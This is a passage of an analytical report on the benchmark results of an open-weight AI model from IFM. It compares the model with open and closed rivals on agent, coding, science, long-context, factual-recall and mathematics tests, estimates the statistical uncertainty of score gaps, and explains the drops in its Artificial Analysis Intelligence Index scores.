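IFM ran the rival models itself on most of the other tests. A shared harness should give every model the same conditions, but a developer knows the best settings for its own model better than for others, and a badly configured rival scores lower. The flagship ranks first among the open models on two tests, and IFM ran the rivals on both. Its other ranks are much the same whether or not IFM ran the rivals, so there is no sign of a large bias.

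Scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, are the hardest to compare because each rival's score comes from the harness its developer specified. The flagship used a method from DeepSeek that clears the tool-call history when the context reaches 95,000 tokens.

The agent had no internet access on two coding tests, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Atlas-QnA. With access, it could have looked up the real fix for many SWE-bench Pro tasks. Blocking access makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents comparison with scores that other developers obtained with access.

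For three tests, IFM used only some of the tasks:

- **Apex-Agents:** 420 text-only tasks, which a classifier selected. The public release has 480.
- **WildClawBench:** 29 English text-only tasks.
- **AutomationBench:** the public tasks. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private ones, which developers can't train on.

The first two selections give no credit for reading images, which some of the full tasks require.

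### The scores

| Test | Flagship | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent work** | | | | | | | | |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,234 | 1,162 | 1,584 | 1,503 | 1,569 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 37.3 | 28.7 | 31.1 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
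| AutomationBench | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 33.5 |
| Apex-Agents | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| MCPMark | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 66.9 |
| BrowseComp | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 77.1 | 44.4 | 84.7 | – | 83.3 |
| WildClawBench | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 52.3 | 34.2 | – | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| **Coding** | | | | | | | | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 80.9 |
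| SciCode | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 53.6 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 38.7 | – | – | 48.8 |

All scores are percentages except the Elo ratings. Nine of the rivals' scores are missing, and IFM doesn't explain why. None of the closed models has a score on SWE-Atlas-QnA, so the flagship ranks first there among only four models.

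IFM published these scores in September, when the flagship's weights were already final, and repeated them unchanged in November. But it revised the scores of some smaller models. The 32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 36.6 to 62.6, because IFM had launched the model as an unfinished "Stage1" version. The 7B's score on SWE-bench Verified, another software engineering test, rose from 70.6 in IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* to 72.4 in November.

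### What the agent has to do

Toolathlon tests agents on work that spans several applications. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes 108 tasks that involve 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to find homework submissions in an email inbox, run each student's Python program, and enter 10 points in the course software if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. When a student has submitted several times, only the latest version counts. A script then checks the final state of the course software.

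The instructions are deliberately vague, so the agent has to work out details such as the right format from examples already in the software. In October 2025, the best model solved 38.6% of the tasks. The flagship scored 65.3% on a later "Verified" version, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. IFM allowed up to 100 steps per task and averaged three runs.

MCPMark also tests tool use. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to applications. The benchmark covers only five applications, and each task uses only one of them. Li and colleagues criticise its instructions for spelling out too many of the steps.

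In τ³-Banking, the agent works in customer support at a financial company. It has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to the customer's account. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. Another language model plays the customer, and the score depends on the final state of the company's database, not on the quality of the conversation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 97 tasks with five attempts each. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the eight models, succeeded in only 37.3% of attempts. IFM used the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted in August, which fixed grading errors in runs where the agent recovers from a problem.

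Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists compiling code, training models and configuring systems as examples of the work. For each task, the agent gets written instructions and an isolated computer environment, and it succeeds only if the result passes every automated test.

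Technical conditions can affect these scores a lot. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Eight didn't allow enough time or computing resources for at least one valid solution, and nine depended on outside software that had changed. One pairing of agent and model improved by 12.1% after the fixes. Time limits may still hold back slow models. When Terminal-Bench tested version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours per task. Artificial Analysis used a standard limit of two hours in its tests on version 2.1, but found that its limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop and had no consistent effect on performance.

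SciCode is the least agent-like of the twelve tests. The model writes Python functions for a scientific problem one step at a time, with background notes from scientists in the prompt. Under the August rules, the grader failed any program that took longer than 60 seconds. Artificial Analysis later raised the limit to 300 seconds because some slow programs were correct, so all eight models' scores may be slightly too low.

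The other tests are more specialised. SWE-bench Pro requires changes to existing software, and SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of questions about a codebase. AutomationBench involves workflows across simulated business applications such as Slack and Salesforce, and Apex-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. WildClawBench is a set of open-ended tasks that GPT-5.4 grades.

### What an Elo rating means

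GDPval-AA consists of 220 office tasks that end in finished files such as reports or spreadsheets. Language models judge the results in pairs, without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis turns these judgments into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, the flagship's expected share of wins against a rival is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{rival}} - R_{\text{flagship}})/400}}$$

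where $R$ is the rating and a tie counts as half a win. Against Luna, the difference is 1,569 − 1,441 = 128 points, which gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{0.32}} \approx 0.32$$

So the judges should prefer the flagship's work in about 32% of comparisons with Luna.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set the rating of human experts at 1,000. Under the rating formula, the flagship should win 93% of comparisons with them. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the judges are language models, which may use different criteria from a client or manager. Epoch AI explains that human experts make the comparisons in OpenAI's original benchmark.

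Artificial Analysis changed the scale in late September and now uses a DeepSeek model rated at 1,600 as its reference, so the flagship's rating of 1,441 can't be compared with newer ratings.

### Counting wins and losses

The next table summarises each pairing. The average gap leaves out GDPval-AA, because Elo points and percentages can't be averaged together.

| Rival | Tests in common | Flagship ahead | Average gap, in points | Flagship's expected wins on GDPval-AA |
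|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 11 | 11 | +17.4 | 83% |
| Inkling | 12 | 8 | +8.0 | 77% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 12 | 8 | +4.2 | 59% |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 2 | −2.5 | 42% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9 | 2 | −3.2 | 41% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 11 | 3 | −4.7 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 1 | −7.1 | 31% |

Among the five open-weight models, the flagship ranks first on Toolathlon and SWE-Atlas-QnA and second on six other tests. It ranks third of four on BrowseComp and fourth of five on WildClawBench, SciCode and SWE-bench Pro.

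The September model card claims that the flagship matches or beats open-weight MoE models up to 2.6 times its size on tool use, terminal work and long workflows. The claim mostly holds against Inkling, the model 2.6 times its size. Inkling scores higher on only four of the twelve tests, and of those only WildClawBench might fall under the claim. But "up to" suggests that the flagship also matches or beats models between the two in size. GLM 5.2 is twice the flagship's size and beats it on nine of eleven tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 7.7 points. MBZUAI was more careful at launch and described the flagship as built to compete with leading open-weight models, which the scores support.

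MiniMax-M3 is the fairest comparison because it is the closest to the flagship in size. On tasks with a fixed set of tools, the flagship leads by 18.7 points on τ³-Banking and 18.9 on MCPMark. On BrowseComp, MiniMax-M3 leads by 10.7 points, failing 16.5% of the questions while the flagship fails 27.2%, although IFM describes the flagship as "not far behind" the leading open models there.

The flagship's coding results are mixed, perhaps partly because it had no reinforcement-learning expert for software engineering. Its second places on Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA may be partly due to its training, which used Terminal-Bench's own harness and tasks much like those in GDPval.

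### A smaller open model that IFM left out

In November, IFM said that at its release the flagship was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agent and coding benchmarks. It ranks first or second on eight of the twelve benchmarks if only the five open-weight models in the table are counted.

IFM's own results for the 32B contradict the broader claim. They include Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of the flagship's total:

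| Test | Flagship | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 79.8 |
| SciCode | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B beats the flagship on all three tests, and on the first two it also beats GLM 5.2. Adding Qwen3.8-27B to the comparison would move the flagship to third on those two tests, so the flagship would rank first or second on six of the twelve. IFM listed these Qwen scores in the 32B's model card at launch.

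Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model with slightly more active parameters than the flagship. The two therefore do a similar amount of computation per token, but the flagship needs far more memory. IFM gives no scores for Qwen on the other nine tests, where the flagship may do better.

### Against the closed models

The flagship wins six of its 29 comparisons with the closed models and loses 23. Three of the wins are by less than one point. It beats both GPT 5.6 models on τ³-Banking, which is its best result against them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it trails all three closed models, by 5.5 to 10.7 points.

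IFM calls these three models "frontier", but their developers had stronger ones. On the June version of GDPval-AA, which also set human experts at 1,000, Artificial Analysis rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,818 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638. If those ratings had barely changed by September, the flagship would win about 10% of comparisons with Fable 5 and 24% with Opus 4.8. The flagship is competitive with some closed commercial models, but it was well behind the best ones on office work.

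### Which gaps could be chance

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so small differences between scores may mean nothing. For tests with a simple pass or fail, the standard error of the gap between two models is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{N_2}}$$

where $p$ is each model's pass rate and $N$ its number of attempts. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. For the flagship and GLM 5.2, the numbers are:

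| Test | Tasks × attempts | Flagship minus GLM 5.2 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified | 108 × 3 | +5.4 | 3.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 97 × 5 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| Apex-Agents | 420 × 1 | −2.1 | 3.0 |
| MCPMark | 129 × 1 | −4.7 | 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 × 3 (flagship 89 × 8) | −7.7 | 3.1 |

Only the gap on Terminal-Bench is clearly larger than chance would explain. IFM ran the flagship eight times on each Terminal-Bench task, or 712 attempts in total, while the standard for the index was three runs per task.

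The formula treats every attempt as independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. It therefore probably underestimates the uncertainty about how the models would compare on new tasks of the same kind.

Even so, GLM 5.2 is probably the better model overall on this kind of work. If each of the eleven tests were a coin toss, GLM 5.2 would win nine or more only about 3% of the time. The flagship's leads over Inkling and MiniMax-M3 on Toolathlon, MCPMark and Terminal-Bench are too large to be chance, except for its 5-point lead over MiniMax-M3 on Terminal-Bench, which is about one and a half standard errors.

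None of the six wins over closed models is large enough to clearly rule out chance. The largest, 5.3 points over Terra on τ³-Banking, is 1.8 standard errors. The half-point lead over Luna on WildClawBench is based on 29 tasks, each worth 3.4 points.

The flagship's two first places among the open models are also uncertain. Its lead over GLM 5.2 is 1.4 standard errors on Toolathlon and only 2.0 points on SWE-Atlas-QnA. IFM doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts for SWE-Atlas-QnA or SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, the flagship, Inkling and MiniMax-M3 are within 1.2 points of each other, so there is little difference between second and fourth place.

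## The developer's tests of reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge

IFM also tested the released flagship on five benchmarks covering science, long documents and factual recall, using the same rival models and reasoning settings as in the agent tests. All five were part of the Artificial Analysis index in August, and IFM followed that firm's rules.

| Test | Flagship | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Luna |
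|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| AA-LCR | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 41.6 | 22.6 | 40.1 | 45.5 | 42.7 |
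| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 32.3 | 70.3 | 60.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 |

All scores are percentages, and higher is better. The flagship ranks second or third among the five open models in every row. It beats all three closed models on non-hallucination and one of them, Terra, on AA-LCR, but loses every other comparison with them.

Since August, Artificial Analysis has used GPT 5.6 Luna, one of the rival models, to judge whether answers to Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience are correct. It chose Luna because the model's grades agreed strongly with human judgment. Luna may still favour answers worded like its own, but most of these questions have short, definite answers, which leaves little room for such bias.

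### Expert science

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 text-only questions, which cover mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, and gives the models no tools. With that many questions, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.5 points. The flagship ties with Inkling and is clearly behind GLM 5.2 (by 9.1 points) and MiniMax-M3 (by 7.0).

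Poor factual recall can't be the whole explanation. MiniMax-M3 has lower AA-Omniscience accuracy than the flagship but scores much higher on this exam, and Inkling has far higher accuracy but scores no higher than the flagship.

CritPt has 70 unpublished, research-level physics problems. Each answer is a number, a formula or a Python function, and the benchmark's own server checks it, so a plausible argument with the wrong result gets no credit. Each model gets five attempts per problem, 350 in total. The flagship got 30 right (8.6%) and GLM 5.2 got 73 (20.9%). The other three open models got between 11 and 19 right.

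The flagship is second among the open models, but it leads Inkling by only 11 answers, which could be chance. It trails GLM 5.2 by 43 answers, and all three closed models are also well ahead of it. In *K2-Horizon*, IFM names expert-level science as the flagship's main gap.

The best models have since moved much further ahead. Artificial Analysis now uses CritPt v2, which also has 70 problems. At its launch, seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, and the index now counts only the other 40.

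GPQA Diamond is much less informative. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen because experts answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. If each model answers the questions once, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 3.4 points. The flagship's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra (87.3 against 86.7) is about one question. Only MiniMax-M3's lead over the flagship, about 11 questions, is large enough to suggest a real difference.

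Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September, the day after the flagship's release, because the test had become saturated. All eight models in the table score between 86.7 and 92.9, so the test does little to distinguish them.

Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model that IFM left out of the flagship's comparison, scores slightly higher than the flagship on Humanity's Last Exam (33.9), GPQA Diamond (90.5) and AA-LCR (77.3). The flagship does better on CritPt, where Qwen3.8-27B scores 5.4, and on both AA-Omniscience measures.

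### Long documents

Each of the 100 questions in AA-LCR comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, such as company reports, legal texts and government consultations. The model has to reason across several of them to find the answer.

The flagship scored 76.0%, and all seven rivals are within five points of it. Even with three runs per question, a five-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the test doesn't clearly separate the flagship from any of them. The answer key also had errors, and on 4 September Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test that corrects 16 of the 100 answers. Every model was graded with the same faulty key, but 16 questions are enough to change the order of scores this close together.

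This is still better evidence of long-context performance than the RULER scores from mid-training, because it tests the finished model on realistic documents. But IFM had trained the flagship on questions of the same design, and 100,000 tokens fill only a fifth of its context window.

### Right, wrong or no answer

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Each answer is a precise fact, such as a name or a date, that only an expert would be likely to know. The model can't look anything up, but the prompt invites it to abstain when unsure.

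The grader sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). *AA-Omniscience* defines accuracy and the hallucination rate, and the non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the latter:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{non-hallucination} = 1 - \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Because the second formula leaves out the correct answers, one has to combine the two scores to get the share of all questions that the flagship answers wrongly:

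$$(1 - 0.230) \times (1 - 0.747) = 0.195$$

The result is 19.5%. The same calculation for Luna gives 53.1%. For all eight models, the results are:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer or partly right | Right minus wrong | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 23.0 | 19.5 | 57.5 | +3.5 | 54% |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.3 | 19.9 | 55.8 | +4.4 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 68.0 | +1.4 | 52% |
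| Inkling | 41.6 | 39.5 | 18.9 | +2.1 | 51% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 22.6 | 23.0 | 54.4 | −0.4 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.1 | 23.6 | 36.3 | +16.5 | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 45.5 | 48.9 | 5.6 | −3.4 | 48% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 42.7 | 53.1 | 4.2 | −10.4 | 45% |

The flagship achieves its high non-hallucination rate mainly by not answering, so IFM is too generous in taking the rate as a sign of "strong factual grounding". When the flagship does answer, it is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, though it should do much better on everyday questions, because the benchmark's developers selected hard ones. A model that never answered would have a perfect non-hallucination rate but would score 0 in the "right minus wrong" column, which is the benchmark's overall index. The flagship scores only 3.5 on that index.

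Which profile is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $w$ points. The flagship then does better than Luna if

$$0.230 - 0.195w > 0.427 - 0.531w$$

which is true when $w$ is greater than about 0.59. So the flagship is the better choice even if a mistake does somewhat less harm than a right answer does good. Luna is better when a guess is useful and easy to check, for example when someone is trying to remember the name of a court case and will recognise it.

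Claude Sonnet 5 is a stronger competitor. It answers 17 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the flagship and only 4 points more incorrectly. By the same calculation, the flagship would be preferable only if a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

For models that know little but abstain reliably, *AA-Omniscience* suggests workflows with tools, where they can look up what they don't know. That fits the agent work IFM designed the flagship for. But an agent also needs background knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise an abbreviation in the question. Web research was one of the flagship's weaker areas.

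IFM doesn't make clear which questions the flagship's score is based on. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the 6,000 questions, and IFM mentions those 600 in its test settings. If the score comes from those 600, the 23.0% accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is too large to distinguish the flagship from GLM 5.2 or Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Contest mathematics

IFM's comparison of the released flagship with its rivals includes no mathematics contest. The contest scores in *K2-Horizon* come from mid-training, when IFM tested a checkpoint after each of the four stages and set the results beside four older open-weight models:

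| Test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.3 | 89.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 81.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 88.5 |
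| MMLU | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 92.8 |

AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers. Between stages 1 and 4, the flagship gained 11.2 points on AIME and 14.2 on GPQA Diamond, but only 0.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Mid-training therefore seems to have improved the flagship's reasoning much more than its knowledge. The largest gain on AIME came in stage 2, when the context window grew from 32K to 128K tokens. The longer window may have helped because hard problems can take very long solutions, but the training data changed at the same time.

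The flagship has the highest AIME score in the table, but its lead over GLM-4.7 is only 0.7 points, or about a fifth of one problem. IFM ran each problem 32 times, which reduces random variation in the score for each problem, but the test still has only 30 problems. Large and small models also now get similar scores on AIME. At the same point in training, IFM's 32B model scored 92.2 and its 3.7B model scored 88.2.

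The testing software seems to have scored some of the rivals too low on GSM8K. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 91.4, while IFM measured 95.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model of the same series. The large model solves 90% of the AIME problems, so it is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic. It probably gave some answers in a form that the software didn't recognise. If so, the flagship's lead on GSM8K means little, and other scores for the large Qwen3.5 may also be too low.

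The table is best used to follow the flagship's own progress, not to rank it against the other models. The flagship's scores come from an unfinished checkpoint. IFM points out that such a checkpoint has an advantage over models with only basic pre-training, because its training has already included instructions and agent work, but a disadvantage against fully trained models like these four. Two of the four are also predecessors of GLM 5.2 and MiniMax-M3, which the released flagship competes with.

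By late 2026, leading AI systems had progressed from school contests to contributing to research mathematics. *K2-Horizon* cites Alpöge and Buckmaster (2026), who used AI to help prove that solutions of the Euler equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The proof also has a version written for the proof checker Lean.

### Finding errors in research papers

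IFM built its own test of research mathematics, MathErrataBench. A model receives the full source text of a preprint, a paper that its authors have posted online, and has to list the mathematical errors in it. The benchmark has 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate solutions.

Most of the 717 known errors come from authors' corrections in later versions of their papers, so these are real mistakes by mathematicians, unlike the artificial errors in some earlier tests. One paper, for example, states in a theorem that the error of a numerical method shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power. Typos and matters of style don't count.

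IFM rates each error by how much work it takes to repair. A minor error needs a short, routine fix. A moderate one needs a new argument or a somewhat weaker claim. A serious one needs an essentially new proof, requires giving up a major result, or cannot be fixed at all. IFM rated 47 of the 717 errors as serious.

Each model reviewed each paper once. Luna then judged which of the known errors the model had found:

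| Model | Errors found | Serious errors found | Found and fully described | Papers with every error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 83.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 24.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 26.4 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 51.5 | 89.4 | 25.2 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 48.8 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
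| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL (open) | 36.8 | 63.8 | 19.5 | 14.0 |
| **Flagship (open)** | 35.7 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 33.5 | 57.4 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 30.7 | 57.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

All figures are percentages. "Fully described" means the model also gave the right severity, the right kind of target (such as a theorem or an algorithm) and, where relevant, the right theorem.

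The flagship came eighth of eleven. It is practically level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, since the standard error of these gaps is about 2.5 points. It is well behind GLM-5.3 and 13 points behind Kimi K3, one of the models that generated its fine-tuning data. IFM says the flagship had no training for this task and expects targeted training to narrow the gap. The comparison is more current than the one in the model card because it includes several of the strongest models of autumn 2026. The closed models Sol, Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash could do even better, because they ran at medium reasoning effort while the others ran at their maximum.

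The scores measure only how many of the known errors a model finds. False alarms don't lower a score, because the authors' corrections don't cover every real mistake and IFM can't assume that an unmatched report is wrong. This favours models that report many errors. Astra reports about 15 per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, but a paper has only 3.6 known errors on average. Roughly 12 of Astra's 15 reports therefore match no known error, and nobody knows how many of those are real, which would matter to a referee who had to check them all. The corrected papers are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

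False claims in the prose were among the hardest errors to catch. The average model found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 35% of the passages that claim more than the mathematics supports. One such passage said that a method converges faster than linearly, when the analysis proved only a linear rate. The flagship found 26.7% of the errors in prose and 40.8% of those in formal results. Together, the eleven models missed 72 errors. One of these was serious, and it was also in the prose.

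The models also often failed to describe errors correctly. The flagship gave a fully correct description of 43% of the errors it found, and Astra of 54% of those it found. Even Astra found and correctly described every known error in only 12% of the papers.

Models have probably become much better at finding errors since 2025, though the tests differ. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* presents an earlier benchmark, SPOT, which contains 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, drawn from 83 published papers. The best model at the time found about a fifth of the errors. In IFM's test, the flagship found 26 of the 47 serious errors and Astra found 45.

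## Independent tests and the model's standing in December 2026

Few outsiders have tested the flagship. Artificial Analysis has done by far the most testing and combines its results into a single number, the Intelligence Index. The flagship scored 47 on launch day. Much lower scores appeared over the next few weeks, although the model hadn't changed.

### The launch score

At the launch, Artificial Analysis was using version 4.1.1 of its index, introduced on 6 August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index is a weighted average of ten scores from nine tests, and IFM published its own results for all nine.

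The launch post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, describes the 47 as a 30-point jump over the flagship's predecessor, which must therefore have scored about 17. The post doesn't name the predecessor, but it could be either of two 70-billion-parameter models from December 2025: K2-V2 or a reasoning model that appears in Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2*. Artificial Analysis now recommends the flagship in place of either and shows no current score for them. The flagship stores more than five times as many parameters and was trained differently at every stage, so the jump doesn't show which change helped most.

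### Do IFM's scores add up to 47?

The index offers a way to check IFM's own results. If they are accurate, their weighted average should come close to the score that Artificial Analysis measured. The weights below are the ones that Artificial Analysis set in June. GDPval-AA needs a conversion first, because its result is an Elo rating $R$:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - 500}{2000}$$

The flagship's rating of 1,441 becomes 47.1.

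| Test | Weight | IFM's score | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 47.1 | 9.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 70.2 | 11.2 |
| τ³-Banking | 14% | 34.0 | 4.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 23.0 | 1.8 |
| SciCode | 8% | 42.7 | 3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 87.3 | 5.2 |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 76.0 | 4.6 |
| CritPt | 6% | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 74.7 | 3.0 |
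| **Total** | **100%** | | **47.8** |

(The last column adds up to 47.7 because of rounding.)

The method seems to work when tested on two rivals. It gives 52.0 for GPT 5.6 Luna and 52.4 for GLM 5.2. Their published scores in August were 52 and 53, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

A published score of 47 could be anything from 46.5 to 47.5 before rounding, so IFM's results are between 0.3 and 1.3 points too high overall. Agreement this close rules out the most serious concern about a developer's own tests, that the scores are inflated across the board. Individual scores could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and a Terminal-Bench score 8 points too high would add only 1.3 points to the total.

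The model directory LLMBase, which takes its benchmark results from Artificial Analysis where it can, gave the flagship a coding score of 61.5. This is also close to IFM's own results for Terminal-Bench and SciCode, which average 61.0 if Terminal-Bench counts double, as it did in the launch index. With equal weights they average only 56.5, so the agreement depends on which weights Artificial Analysis used.

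The eight other tests in IFM's comparison, including Toolathlon, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Pro, were not in the launch index, so the agreement doesn't cover them.

### Why the score fell to 37.8 and then to 31

LLMBase also listed an intelligence score of 37.8 on 6 September, three days after the launch. The difference comes from a change in the index. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.2 to 4 September and version 4.3 to 7 September, so LLMBase listed its score while version 4.2 was current.

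Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, the test on which the flagship had its highest score, and cut the weight of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 16% to 10%. It also added two hard tests with a combined weight of 25%:

- **AA-Briefcase** has 91 office tasks set in four business projects that run over several weeks. The agent works offline with thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and gets up to 500 turns per task.
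- **GDP.pdf** has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. An answer counts only if it meets every one of the task's criteria.

With the new weights, IFM's scores on the retained tests would contribute 31.6 points. To reach 37.8, the flagship would need to average about 25% on the two new tests. That is plausible, since Artificial Analysis reported that even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 33.2% on GDP.pdf.

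By late October, Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 31 points. Its page doesn't list the index version, but the date fits 4.3.2, a minor revision of 4.3, which had replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and τ³-Banking with private tasks from AutomationBench. On IFM's scores, the two old tests had contributed 8.7 of the flagship's 37.8 points. If its other results stayed the same, the replacements contributed only about 2 of a possible 15 points. The estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis also changed its Elo scales in that period, but it suggests that the flagship's 70.2% on the older Terminal-Bench is weak evidence of how well it handles harder terminal work.

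Other models fell by similar amounts:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| Flagship | 47 | 31 | −16 |

Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The flagship's score dropped only because the tests changed, since its weights were final before the launch. Comparing its launch score of 47 with a rival's score from October or later would make the flagship look much stronger than it is.

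### What an independent test can and can't rule out

Artificial Analysis has no stake in the flagship's success. It chooses the tests, gives every model the same prompts and scores all answers by the same rules, which mostly removes concerns about a developer's choice of benchmarks and settings.

Rerunning a test doesn't rule out that the model was trained on it, though. About 80% of the launch index's weight was on tests with public tasks and answers, which can end up in training data. IFM's clean-up of its pre-training data covered only one test in the index, GPQA Diamond.

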